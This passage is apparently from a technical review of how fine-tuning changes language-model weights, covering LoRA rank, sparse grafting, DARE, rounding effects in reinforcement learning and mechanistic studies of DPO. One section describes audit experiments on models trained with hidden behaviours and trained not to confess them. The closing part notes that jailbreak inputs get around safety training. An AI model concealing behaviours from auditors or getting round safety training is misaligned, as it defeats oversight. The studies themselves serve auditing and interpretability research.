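| LoRA, rank 8 | at most 8 | 87.0% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | at most 64 | 87.2% |
| Full fine-tuning | above 400 | 87.5% |

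Full fine-tuning did not produce a low-rank update, even on a task that a rank-one adapter could learn almost as well. The rank of a LoRA update therefore reflects the developer's setting, not the behaviour. If a developer sets r = 8, the update to each matrix will have at most eight directions whatever the model learns, so finding eight directions in the weight difference only recovers that setting.

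The scaling constant α also affects the rank. With rank-768 adapters, which place no real limit on the rank of these matrices, the effective rank was above 100 when α was twice the adapter rank and below 50 when α was 8. With rank-64 adapters, the choice of α made little difference to MNLI accuracy, which was 87.2% and 86.7%. Two models can therefore perform a task about equally well even though their updates differ in rank because of α.

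### Intruder dimensions

LoRA and full fine-tuning also affect the finished matrix differently. Shuttleworth and colleagues compared the singular vectors of W_post with those of W_base. They call a singular vector of W_post an "intruder dimension" if its cosine similarity with every singular vector of W_base is below a chosen threshold. Because intruder dimensions are defined on W_post, they differ from the leading directions of ΔW, although a large leading direction can create one.

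A vector can have low cosine similarity with every one of the base model's singular vectors, even though together they span the whole space, because it can have a small component along each. For example, a vector with equal components along 4,096 perpendicular directions has a cosine similarity of 1/√4,096, or about 0.016, with each of them.

In LLaMA2-7B models trained on mathematics or code, LoRA produced intruder dimensions among the top ten singular vectors at ranks up to 256. Fully fine-tuned models had almost none, as did a mathematics model trained with LoRA at rank 2,048. The number of directions an update is spread over helps to explain the difference. An update with a Frobenius norm of 10 and only one direction has a singular value of 10, which may be large enough to rank among the largest in the base matrix. If the same norm is spread evenly over 400 directions, each singular value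 is 0.5, too small to add a new vector near the top.

Shuttleworth and colleagues tested what the intruders do by multiplying the largest one in each matrix by a factor below 1. They measured accuracy on the new task and forgetting, which is the rise in the model's loss on text like its original training data. In a rank-8 RoBERTa model trained on QQP, a factor of 0.7 reduced forgetting by 33.2% without changing accuracy. In a rank-256 LLaMA2-7B model trained on mathematics problems, a factor of 0.3 reduced forgetting by 33.3% and lowered accuracy by 0.1%. Weakening a neighbouring vector inherited from the base model made forgetting worse, so the improvement was specific to the intruders.

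In these models, the most prominent new direction, or intruder, contributed more to a side effect of training than to performance on the task. Nearly removing it reduced accuracy more when the adapter had few other directions. Scaling it by a factor of 0.1 made the rank-1 adapter for MNLI lose 18.7% of its accuracy and the rank-8 adapter lose 5.1%. Shuttleworth and colleagues conclude that an intruder's full size is often unnecessary, but the low-rank models still depended on the direction itself.

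### Controlling behaviour with a high-rank difference

A weight difference doesn't need low rank to control a behaviour. Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, trained models to solve programming problems by reinforcement learning. The strict reward required a program to pass every test, while looser versions ignored tests with long inputs, so a slow program could pass too. Each model started from the same weights, and the largest had 32 billion parameters. To move between a loosely trained and a strictly trained model, they computed

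θ_new = θ_loose + λ(θ_strict − θ_loose)

Values of λ between 0 and 1 give a mixture of the two models. A value of 2 goes past the strict model by the distance between the two models.

The choice of tests used in the reward changed the kinds of mistake the models made. When a 32-billion-parameter model's reward used only tests with inputs shorter than 1,000, 17.3% of its answers to hard problems ran out of time or memory, compared with 8.7% when the reward used all the tests. Wrong answers and crashes together made up 37.5% of answers with the shorter tests and 49.0% with all the tests. Applying the weight difference reproduced this trade-off and extended it. As λ rose from −0.5 to 1.5, the share of hard problems solved stayed nearly constant, while failures from time and memory limits fell and other failures rose.

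At λ = 2, the model's programs also ran 1.14 times as fast on average as the strict model's (95% confidence interval 1.04 to 1.27) on 141 problems that both models solved. More extreme values of λ produced many answers that the grader could not read.

Zheng and colleagues report that the matrices in this weight difference are high-rank, with the squared changes spread almost evenly over most layers. Exchanging only the middle half of the layers between the models reproduced the full change in behaviour, even though the changes in the other layers were of similar size. A researcher could not have worked out where to look for the behaviour from the rank or sizes of the changes.

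The high rank doesn't prove that the behaviour needs many directions. The two models came from separate training runs, and each run may have changed the weights in ways unrelated to the reward. Subtraction cancels those changes only if they were the same in both runs, so some of the rank could come from them. The edit also moves all the directions together, so it tests the difference as a whole.

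The difference is also not specific to efficiency. Suppressing slow programs made wrong answers more common, and although the overall success rate stayed steady, results on individual problems varied considerably. Across the tested values of λ, the models solved 24.4% of the hard problems at every value, 28.5% at none, and the remaining 47.2% at only some. Zheng and colleagues suggest that training with LoRA or with some layers frozen might produce a more localised direction.

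### How a spread-out difference can have a concentrated effect

Suppose a weight difference has one singular value of 5 and 400 singular values of 1. The largest accounts for 25/425, or 5.9%, of the squared norm, so by that measure the difference looks spread out over many directions.

Suppose that prompts which bring out the behaviour give the matrix an input with a component of 2 along the largest piece's input direction and 0.05 along each of the others. The largest piece adds 5 × 2 = 10 to the output in its own direction. The other pieces each add 0.05 in mutually perpendicular directions, for a combined length of √400 × 0.05 = 1. The piece with 5.9% of the squared weight change therefore produces 99% of the squared change in the output. Later layers can concentrate the effect further, because output changes in directions those layers don't use have no effect on the answer.

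The piece that matters may not be the largest, as in the earlier example with two non-zero entries, so a researcher who kept only the ten largest pieces might discard it.

The choice of measure matters as well. The difference with 401 pieces has an effective rank of about 397. Its stable rank, another common measure, is only 17. Stable rank divides the squared Frobenius norm by the square of the largest singular value, so it depends much more on how far the leading piece stands out:

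stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σₙ²) / σ₁²

A high effective rank in one study and a low stable rank in another therefore need not conflict.

### Keeping only the leading direction

The most direct test of the leading directions comes from work on hidden behaviours. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring to users or secretly favouring a country. They trained some on synthetic documents that describe the behaviour and others on chat transcripts that demonstrate it. They then trained the models not to confess to it.

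Naphade, Ramanathan and colleagues introduced a method called SVD rank truncation in *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026), a workshop paper. It replaces each matrix in the weight difference with its largest rank-one piece:

W_new = W_base + σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ

*SVD on Weight Differences for Model Auditing*, a post about the method, describes how the researchers asked each edited model 15 general questions designed to bring out a confession. GPT-5 read the replies and proposed ten possible hidden behaviours, and a separate model judged whether any of them was correct. The researchers repeated the experiment nine times.

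The method identified the behaviour in 85% to 98% of attempts on models trained on documents, but in only 18% to 38% on models trained on transcripts. Ordinary prompting succeeded about 40% of the time on the transcript models, according to the post, so the method gave no advantage there. It also did poorly on behaviours that appear only in certain contexts, such as data poisoning, but did well on more open ones, such as deferring to users.

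The post suggests that the largest piece of each matrix holds the hidden behaviour while smaller pieces hold the training not to confess, but it calls this explanation unverified. In the adapter it examines most closely, most matrices had a stable rank between 1 and 2. The largest piece's share of the squared norm is one divided by the stable rank, so in those matrices it held at least half of the change. Adapters trained on transcripts were less concentrated, which fits the explanation.

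Another possibility is that removing any part of the adapter disrupts the training not to confess. Keeping a random rank-one piece of equal size, or shrinking the whole adapter, would test this, but the post reports neither control. Other methods also succeed on the document models, which Sheshadri and colleagues found easier to audit in general. The workshop paper's second method, adversarial decoding, performed as well as truncation by amplifying differences in next-token scores, without isolating any direction in the weights.

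The experiment mainly tests whether a model will describe its behaviour, not whether it exhibits it. Training documents describe the behaviour, and models trained on them confessed 59% of the time even before the training against confession, compared with 10.5% for models trained on transcripts. One model had learned to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. After truncation, it admitted that it might be too agreeable with users who claim certain professional affiliations. This gives an auditor a useful lead, but measuring how the truncated model treats such users would better test whether the leading direction carries the behaviour.

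All 56 models used LoRA, which may help concentrate the change. Shuttleworth and colleagues point out that multiplying two matrices amplifies differences between their singular values. If A and B each have singular values of 2 and 1 along matching directions, their product has singular values of 4 and 1. When they fixed A so that all its singular values were equal and trained only B, far fewer large intruder dimensions appeared. The leading direction might hold much less of the behaviour after full fine-tuning, but the post does not settle this.

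Truncation to one direction failed on a model with many hidden habits. The model had learned in training to exploit 52 supposed biases of reward models, the programs that score answers during training, such as a preference for numbers written with a decimal place. Again given ten guesses, the investigator identified none of the biases when the researchers kept one direction per matrix, and three when they kept two or three directions. With three directions, it also began to suspect that reward models were involved. The stable ranks in this adapter were much higher than in the AuditBench models, so the post suggests using stable rank to decide how many directions to keep. An auditor would still have to try several numbers of directions, since the stable rank doesn't show how many hidden behaviours a model has.

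## Sparse changes: how many altered parameters are needed

A rank-one piece of a weight difference still changes nearly every entry of its matrix. Researchers can instead keep the fine-tuned values of a few individual entries and reset the rest to their base values. If the model still shows the behaviour, the selected entries pass the sufficiency test.

### Grafting a few thousand weights

Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on 13 classification tasks and looked for a small set of weights that could account for each new skill. They copied selected weights from the fine-tuned model into the base model, a procedure they call grafting:

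θ_graft = θ_pre + γ ⊙ (θ_ft − θ_pre)

The mask γ has one entry for each model weight. The entry is 1 if the weight takes its fine-tuned value and 0 if it keeps its base value. The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication.

Small masks made by selecting the weights that moved furthest in training performed poorly, so Panigrahi and colleagues used such a mask only as a starting point. They began with the 0.001% of weights that had moved most and let every mask entry vary between 0 and 1. Keeping the weights of both models fixed, they adjusted the entries by gradient descent to reduce the grafted model's errors on the task. They stopped after 100 steps so that the mask stayed close to its starting point.

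The resulting masks covered at most 0.01% of the model, fewer than 8,500 weights. With the larger training sets, the grafted models kept at least 95% of the fine-tuned models' accuracy on every task. Average accuracy fell from 92.0% to 91.3% on single-sentence tasks and from 84.3% to 80.9% on two-sentence tasks.

Like the 90% target for intrinsic dimension, a 95% target is lenient for tasks with two possible answers, because guessing already gives 50% accuracy. On QNLI, where the model decides whether a sentence answers a question, accuracy fell from 88.0% for the fine-tuned model to 84.7% for the grafted model, so the graft kept 91% of the improvement over guessing. The two models also gave different answers to about 11% of the questions, so the graft matched the fine-tuned model's accuracy more closely than its individual answers.

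Changes to the other 99.99% of the weights affected behaviour too. The fine-tuned QNLI model's confidence differed from its accuracy by 10.2 points on average, compared with 1.0 for the grafted model. The changes left out of the graft made the model overconfident while adding a few points of accuracy.

The best evidence that the masks are task-specific comes from a model trained on eight tasks at once. Panigrahi and colleagues searched its weight difference for a separate mask for each task. The masks overlapped very little, and each graft helped mainly with its own task and similar ones. Combining the masks of several tasks kept about 70% of the gains on those tasks and had little effect on unrelated ones.

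The search uses labelled examples to choose which changes to keep. This is itself a form of training, so it could create some of the skill it seems to find. But the search did not always succeed, which suggests that it can't create a skill from any weight difference. The main experiments used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. With AdamW, a more common optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight separately, the search found no small graft that worked well in models trained on a single task. Small grafts worked again when the researchers penalised the total movement of the weights during fine-tuning. Whether a skill fits into a few thousand weights therefore depends on the training method as well as the skill.

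Biases, the constants that layers add to their outputs, make up about 0.1% of the model. Training only the biases gave 87.8% on QNLI, nearly as good as full fine-tuning. But copying the biases from a fully fine-tuned model into the base model did not reproduce the skill. Training can put a skill in the biases when nothing else is allowed to change, but ordinary fine-tuning puts it in other parameters.

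### Dropping most of the changes at random

Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, removed most of a weight difference without choosing which entries to keep. Their method, DARE (Drop And REscale), sets each change δ to zero with probability p and enlarges the rest:

δ_new = 0 with probability p, or δ / (1 − p) with probability 1 − p

The average of δ_new is δ, so a layer that receives the same input gives the same output on average.

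For example, suppose that 10,000 changes each add 0.0001 to an output, for a total of 1. Dropping 90% at random leaves about 1,000 changes, each rescaled to add 0.001, so the total is still about 1, with a typical error of 0.03. Dropping 99% leaves about 100 changes that add 0.01 each, and the typical error rises to 0.1. But if a single change had supplied the whole total, dropping 90% would reduce the total to zero nine times in ten and raise it to 10 otherwise. Yu and colleagues' proof covers only the average over random draws. A single draw works reliably only if the effect is also spread over many changes.

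Experiments suggest that fine-tuned models often need only a small fraction of their weight changes. Models trained for instruction following, mathematics and programming kept most of their performance after losing 90% of these changes. WizardMath-70B, a mathematics model, still performed well after losing 99%, while the versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters failed at that level. Larger models add up more terms in each output, which may be why they can lose more of their changes.

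Rescaling the remaining changes was essential. With 90% of the changes removed, WizardMath-7B's activations had a cosine similarity to the originals of above 0.95 with rescaling and about 0.68 without it.

Random selection also beat keeping the largest changes in most comparisons. Rescaling the remaining changes made selection by size much worse. With the smallest 70% of changes removed, a 7-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 46.7% without rescaling to 0.4% with it. Scaling up a random sample can make up for the removed changes, but the largest changes are not a representative sample.

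How many of the changes are redundant depends on which model counts as the base. WizardCoder-Python-13B comes from Code Llama, which was made by training Llama 2 much further on code. Yu and colleagues found that many of WizardCoder's changes from Llama 2 were larger than 0.01, and that dropping 10% of all the changes from Llama 2 reduced its score on a programming test from 63.4% to zero. Its changes from Code Llama were usually below 0.0002. They conclude that DARE works when the changes are small, roughly within 0.002.

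Yu and colleagues also deleted 10% of WizardMath-13B's full weights, base values included, and its GSM8K score fell from 64.2% to 0.4%. They infer that fine-tuning unlocks abilities already in the base model rather than introducing new ones. The experiment only weakly supports that claim. Deleting base weights damages everything the model needs to produce an answer, including its ability to write, so the score would collapse whether the mathematical ability came from the base model or from fine-tuning.

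### What a sufficient subset shows

If a random tenth of the changes can produce an ability, finding a much smaller chosen set that also produces it doesn't prove that the ability exists only in that set, because many different sets could be enough. In the example with 10,000 equal changes, nearly any 1,000 of them would produce the ability after rescaling, so a researcher who found one such set would have no reason to consider it special.

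The two experiments aren't directly comparable, because DARE keeps far more weights than a graft and makes each remaining change ten times as large. It doesn't show that a random tenth of the changes would be enough at their trained values. Panigrahi and colleagues also tried random sets as small as their masks, and these did much worse. The masks therefore picked out weights that are unusually effective for the task, though other weights may also be able to support it.

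Resetting only the grafted weights to their base values would show whether they are necessary or whether the other changes can produce the same skill. Studies of safety-critical weights rely on removal for this reason.

### Reinforcement learning changes a minority of stored weights

Reinforcement learning seems to produce sparse weight differences without the separate step that grafting and DARE apply after training. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared ten public models before and after reinforcement learning. The models covered seven algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, which reward a model's own answers, and DPO, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

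Reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights unchanged, so it altered roughly 5 to 30%. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had more than 8,000 steps of this training, 86.0% of the weights were unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, left only 6 to 15% unchanged.

The changes were spread across the layers, and nearly every matrix had a similar share of changed entries, although the small layer-normalisation parameters hardly changed. In all four models that Mukherjee and colleagues measured, the average rank of the updates was over 99% of the maximum. As the earlier diagonal matrix illustrates, a sparse change can have full rank, and full rank doesn't show how many directions the behaviour needs.

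Separate training runs tended to change the same weights. When two DPO runs differed only in their random seed, about 60% of the weights changed in one had also changed in the other, against 36.7% expected by chance. When the seed, data and algorithm all differed, 59.1% of the first model's changed weights had also changed in the second (23.0% by chance), and 33.2% of the second model's had also changed in the first (12.9% by chance).

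Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated the training from the start, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. With DPO, average accuracy on a set of reasoning tests was 41.9%, compared with 40.3% for full training. With PRIME, an algorithm that also rewards intermediate steps, accuracy on mathematics problems was 72.2%, compared with 69.8%. Freezing the other weights therefore did not reduce accuracy in either case. However, identifying which weights to update required a full training run, so the experiment doesn't show that the right weights could have been predicted beforehand.

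They also report that the restricted and full models had nearly identical weights. In the DPO pair, 94.0% of the weights agreed to within 0.00001, and all agreed to within 0.0001. The second tolerance is loose for this kind of training. At a learning rate of 0.0000005, which the public PRIME model used, 400 steps in the same direction would move a weight by only about 0.0002. Even before fine-tuning, many weights would probably be within 0.0001 of their final values, so the accuracy results are better evidence than the match in weights.

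### How rounding hides small updates

Most of these models store their weights in bfloat16, a number format with only two or three significant digits. The gap between neighbouring values grows with the size of the number. Near 0.01 the gap is about 0.00006, so an update of 0.00001 leaves the stored weight unchanged because the result rounds back to the old value.

Training software usually also keeps a more precise 32-bit copy of the weights, in which small updates add up. If a weight starts exactly on a bfloat16 value near 0.01 and each step adds 0.00001, the bfloat16 value stays the same for three steps and changes on the fourth, when the total passes half the gap to the next bfloat16 value. With steps of 0.000001, a typical learning rate for reinforcement learning, the change would take 31 steps in the same direction. Updates that often reverse direction might never change the bfloat16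 value.

Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that in models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, about 99% of the weights had a non-zero gradient at each training step, yet about 99% of the stored bfloat16 values did not change. They calculated from the sizes of the weights and of the optimiser's steps that rounding alone should hide 95 to 98% of single-step updates. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports that 99.3 to 99.4% of the values in a 30-billion-parameter model were unchanged per update in five training settings. In a format with finer rounding, 2.4% of the values changed instead of less than 1%.

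These figures are for single steps, so they are not directly comparable with the 5 to 30% of weights that change over a whole run. They do conflict with Mukherjee and colleagues' claim that about 70% of the weights in the PRIME model are untouched throughout training. Most of those weights probably received many updates too small to alter the stored value.

In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation by raising the learning rate, and most of the sparsity disappeared. They also criticise the original count, which treated two values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. Near 0.001, adjacent bfloat16 values are about 0.000008 apart, so a weight could move to the next value and still count as unchanged. When they counted every change in the stored value and used newer models, they still found more weights unchanged after reinforcement learning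 (36 to 92%) than after supervised fine-tuning (0.6 to 19%).

Rounding affects behaviour as well as measurement, because an update that rounding removes has no effect on the answers of a model running in bfloat16. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026) treats this as a fault in training, since the rounded copy that generates the answers lags behind the more precise copy trained on them. The paper proposes rounding up or down at random, with probabilities that make the stored weight correct on average.

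### Training data or learning rate

Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the sparsity mainly to training on text close to what the model would already write, which should require little change. Removing both the penalty for drifting from the original model and the limits on gradient size made almost no difference (68.8% of weights were unchanged without them and 69.8% with them). The source of the data seemed to matter much more. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers left 91.2% of weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar data left only about 7% unchanged.

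Learning rate is a competing explanation. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) lists the learning rates used to train the public models in the original comparison. The supervised stage of Eurus-2-7B used a rate of 0.00002, forty times the rate of the reinforcement learning that followed. Larger steps are more likely to exceed the rounding threshold, so comparing these two stages can't separate the effect of the rewards from that of the step size. The gap was smaller for a 70-billion-parameter Tulu model, whose supervised stage used a rate of 0.000002, only twice the rate of one of the reinforcement-learning runs.

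The two explanations may be connected. Miahi and Belilovsky found that learning rates above about 0.000005 made their reinforcement learning unstable, so developers have a practical reason to use the small updates that rounding hides. Isolating the effect of the data would require training on familiar and unfamiliar text with the same learning rate and number of steps.

Supervised fine-tuning doesn't always produce dense changes either. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) measured two models produced by supervised fine-tuning on mathematics. Both started from the 1.5-billion-parameter model that Zhu and colleagues used for several comparisons.

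| Model trained from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Training | Weights unchanged | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 53.8% | Zhu and colleagues |
| DeepCoder-1.5B-Preview | Reinforcement learning, code | 45.5% | Zhu and colleagues |
| NV-ProRL-v2 | Reinforcement learning, mixed tasks | 36.3% | Zhu and colleagues |
| lul-SFT | Supervised, mathematics | 12.1% | *Sparsity Curse* |
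| MiniMath | Supervised, mathematics | 60.4% | *Sparsity Curse* |

The two papers may not count changes in exactly the same way, but the supervised models alone range from 12% to 60%. The share of unchanged weights is not enough to identify the kind of training a model received, let alone what it learned.

### Why different runs change the same weights

Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding can't be the whole explanation, because the 32-bit copy keeps accumulating small updates. Some weights must keep receiving larger or more consistent updates than others. In their theory, reinforcement learning keeps each step small, the structure of the base model directs it towards certain weights, and rounding hides the weaker updates elsewhere.

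One study compared five runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. In one layer, 55% to 60% of the entries that changed in at least one of two runs changed in both, depending on the type of matrix, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance. The changes formed stripes along rows or columns. They tended to fall on weights that were small to begin with, and less often on "principal weights", the largest entries in a low-rank approximation of the base matrix.

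Rounding hides fewer updates to small weights, which complicates the overlap results of both research groups. Every run from the same base model starts with the same small weights, so the changed weights in two runs could overlap more than chance predicts even if the runs learned unrelated things. A better baseline would choose random weights of similar size. The stripes and the lower rate of change in principal weights suggest some further structure, although principal weights also tend to be large.

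To test whether the base model's structure determines which parameters change, Zhu and colleagues rotated the value and output matrices of attention in selected layers of Qwen3-4B-Base. The two rotations cancel out, so the model's outputs stay the same. After reinforcement learning, the overlap between the parameters changed in this model and those changed in an ordinary run fell to chance level in the rotated layers and stayed high in the others.

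They call this strong causal evidence that the base model's geometry determines where updates go. But a rotation mixes the entries of a matrix, so even an identical change in what the layer computes would appear at different positions, and that alone could explain why the overlap collapsed. The experiment is more informative about maps of changed weights, because two base models with identical behaviour received the same kind of training and the positions of their changed weights no longer matched in the rotated layers.

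Training with some weights frozen gives better evidence that the chosen weights matter. When Zhu and colleagues trained only the small or non-principal weights, about 70% of the model, its outputs diverged from the base model's nearly as fast as in full training, and its final accuracy was comparable. Training only the most principal half of the weights slowed learning and gave worse results. Both sets were chosen using only the base model, so the experiment shows which weights reinforcement learning can use effectively without relying on an earlier run to select them. However, the more successful set still includes most of the model, and neither set isolates the weights behind a particular behaviour.

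The set of changed weights can also differ while performance stays much the same. *Do We Need Adam?* (2026) found that plain SGD performed competitively with AdamW in reinforcement learning while changing far fewer weights. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal in which storing the weights in 32-bit format removed most of the sparsity without improving performance. If two released models differ in only 20% of their stored weights, any difference in their behaviour must come from that 20%. But which weights are in that 20% depends partly on the optimiser, the learning rate and the number format, as well as on what the model learned.

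## How safety training changed the weights: two mechanistic studies

In 2024, two research groups tried to explain how the weight changes from safety training affect what a model writes, which a map of those changes doesn't show. One group trained GPT-2 to write less toxic text, and the other trained small models to reject unsafe requests in an artificial language. Both used the weight difference as a starting point and relied on activations, labelled examples and interventions for the explanation.

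### Finding toxic vectors in GPT-2

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used direct preference optimization (DPO) to make GPT-2 Medium, a model with 355 million parameters, less toxic. DPO takes two continuations of the same prompt and trains the model to make the preferred one more likely and the rejected one less likely than they were in the original model. The loss for one pair is

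loss = −log σ(β log P − β log N)

P is the preferred continuation's probability in the new model divided by its probability in the original, and N is the same ratio for the rejected continuation. The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the constant β scales the comparison between P and N. Both ratios start at 1, and the loss falls as P rises above N.

To find weights that promote toxic text, Lee and colleagues used the fact that an MLP block's output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

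MLP(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ, with mᵢ = f(kᵢ·x)

Each neuron takes the dot product of the residual stream x and its key vector kᵢ, then applies an activation function f to get its activation mᵢ. The block adds the neuron's value vector vᵢ, scaled by mᵢ, to the residual stream. The key and value vectors are weights. GPT-2 Medium has 24 layers with 4,096 neurons each, so it has 98,304 value vectors.

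The researchers then trained a linear probe, a classifier defined by a single direction, to tell toxic comments from harmless ones using the model's final-layer activations. They split 561,808 labelled comments between training and validation, and the probe reached 94% accuracy. They selected the 128 value vectors closest in direction to the probe's and looked at which words each one made more likely. Many promoted swear words or insults.

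Lee and colleagues showed that these directions affect the output. They gave the model 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text and scored the results with an automatic classifier. Subtracting a multiple of one toxic value vector from the final residual stream reduced the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305. Subtracting the probe direction reduced it to 0.245, and DPO reduced it to 0.208.

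### How small changes added up

DPO barely changed the weights. Every parameter vector had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version. Cosine similarity alone is a loose limit, since two vectors of equal length with a similarity of 0.99 still differ by 14% of that length, but the average norm difference was also below 0.00001. The toxic value vectors were practically unchanged, but their activations were lower on the same prompts.

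Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO had not removed the ability to produce toxic text. In their account, many small weight changes in earlier layers add up to an "offset" that shifts the residual stream away from the inputs that activate toxic neurons. Making those neurons easier to activate brought toxicity back to about its original level, which supports their conclusion.

Most value vectors in the layers just before the toxic neuron they examined had moved in the opposite direction to the shift in the residual stream. These changes still produced the shift because GPT-2's activation function gives inactive neurons a slightly negative activation instead of zero. Suppose 10,000 neurons each have an activation of −0.1, and training moves each value vector by 0.001 opposite to some direction u. Each change adds (−0.1) × (−0.001) = 0.0001 along u, for a total of 1. Someone who had only the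 weight difference could easily have got the direction of the effect backwards.

The choice of training data may have favoured this account. The researchers produced the toxic continuations by steering GPT-2 with the same probe they used to find the toxic value vectors. DPO therefore trained the model to avoid text made partly with the probe's direction, so it's less surprising that this direction mattered. Toxic neurons could also become less active without causing most of the fall in toxicity.

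### How much the toxic neurons explain

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (including Lee, who also co-wrote the earlier paper) tested this possibility on GPT-2 Medium and three larger models in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024). They ran each original model but fixed the activations of selected neurons at their post-DPO averages, a form of activation patching. If DPO worked mainly by quieting toxic neurons, patching those neurons should have produced most of its effect.

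| Average toxicity score | GPT-2 Medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| 256 most toxic neurons patched | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| All toxicity-reducing neurons patched | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |
| After DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |

The 256 value vectors closest to the probe accounted for 24% of the reduction in GPT-2 Medium, 17% in Mistral and about 3% in the other two models. They make up 0.26% of GPT-2 Medium's MLP neurons, so they had far more influence than average there. But most of the effect came from elsewhere, so the original explanation was incomplete. The test used averages over all prompts and did not reproduce how each neuron's activation varied between prompts.

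Yang and colleagues found that DPO slightly shifted activations across all the MLP neurons. After DPO, between 52% and 58% of the neurons, depending on the model, contributed less to the toxic direction and the rest contributed more, for a net reduction.

A neuron's contribution to toxicity depends on the sign of its activation and the sign of its value vector's alignment with the probe, so neurons fall into four groups. For example, a neuron with a toxic value vector and an activation of −0.1 slightly reduces toxicity, and lowering its activation to −0.2 reduces toxicity further. Among the neurons that helped reduce toxicity, activations fell in those with toxic value vectors and rose in those whose value vectors point the other way. Lee and colleagues' explanation had covered only neurons with toxic value vectors and positive activations.

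Patching all four groups of neurons roughly matched or exceeded DPO's effect. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers chose only neurons that contributed less toxicity after DPO and left out those that contributed more. Patching neurons chosen this way should reduce toxicity if the measure of each neuron's contribution is at all accurate.

In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues changed the activations of 55% of the neurons by 1%, up or down depending on the two signs, without using the activations after DPO. Toxicity fell to DPO's level or below in all four models, so small shifts spread over many neurons can be enough. However, the edited models' continuations of Wikipedia sentences matched the originals less well than the DPO models' did, so the edit affected more than toxicity.

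Both papers report that the weights moved very little and the toxic value vectors survived. They differ mainly on how much of the effect passes through those vectors. Both rely on a probe that treats toxicity as one direction. When Yang and colleagues tried three toxic directions in GPT-2 Medium, the same neuron could be toxic along one and anti-toxic along another, so the four groups may depend on the choice of direction.

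### Unsafe requests in an artificial language

Toxicity depends partly on vocabulary, but a request can be unsafe even if each of its words is harmless on its own. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, give the example of "design", which is safe when the object is a bicycle and unsafe when it is a bomb, although asking for the history of bombs is safe. They built an artificial language in which safety also depends on how words are combined, so that they knew exactly which requests were unsafe and why.

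A request in this language contains two task tokens and a string of text tokens. Each task token stands for a rule that replaces every symbol with another, and the model must apply both rules to the text. A probabilistic grammar generates the text by expanding general categories into more specific ones at random. Whether a request counts as unsafe depends on the combination of its tasks and the category its text came from.

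Jain and colleagues first trained small transformers on the grammar and then to follow instructions. Finally, they trained the models to answer unsafe requests with a single "null" token and safe ones as before. The base model in this study is the instruction-tuned model, so the weight difference comes only from the safety training.

They compared supervised fine-tuning on the desired answers, unlearning (which also made the undesired answers less likely) and DPO.

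All three methods separated the activations of safe and unsafe requests into two clusters, especially in the deeper layers. DPO and unlearning separated them more than supervised fine-tuning did. The cluster of unsafe requests also became narrower: one direction accounted for nearly 62% of its spread, compared with 12% for the safe cluster. Some of this probably comes from the experimental design, since every unsafe request had the same correct answer and the safe ones had many.

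### Writing in directions the old layer could not

To explain the clusters, Jain and colleagues examined the first matrix of the MLP blocks in the last two layers. Their explanation uses the null space of a matrix, which is the set of inputs that the matrix turns into zero. Take a matrix that adds its two inputs together and always gives zero as its second output:

W(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ + x₂, 0)

The input (1, −1) gives (0, 0), so it is in the null space, and any part of an input along that direction has no effect on the layer's output. The matrix's second output is always zero, so no input can produce (0, 1). The directions that a matrix cannot write in, such as (0, 1) here, form the null space of its transpose, Wᵀ.

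Jain and colleagues describe safety training as moving unsafe inputs into the null space of the weights, which could suggest that the layer ignores them. Their measurements show something different. The outputs of ΔW pointed mainly in directions that the old matrix could not write in, or wrote in only weakly. In the example, training might add

ΔW(x₁, x₂) = (0, 3x₁)

Suppose a typical safe request gives the layer the input (0, 2) and a typical unsafe one gives it (2, 0). The old matrix turns both into (2, 0), so later layers receive no information that distinguishes them. After training, the safe request still produces (2, 0), but the unsafe one produces (2, 6). A change like this can separate the two kinds of request without altering the output for the safe one.

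In the standard transformer design, the first MLP matrix has four times as many outputs as inputs, so it can't write in at least three quarters of the output dimensions. Even a random direction would have about 87% of its length in those dimensions, so a large component there would not be remarkable by itself. Further instruction training without a safety objective is a better baseline, and the changes from that training had a smaller component in these dimensions.

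The output directions of ΔW don't show which requests it affects. To find this out, Jain and colleagues ran the model on safe and unsafe requests and measured σᵢ(vᵢ·a), the amount each leading direction of ΔW contributes for an input a. The contributions were large for unsafe requests and close to zero for safe ones. When inputs designed to get around the safety training succeeded, they produced activations similar to those of safe requests, so ΔW had little effect on them. Measuring σᵢ(vᵢ·a) later inspired a monitor for unusual behaviour in fine-tuned models.

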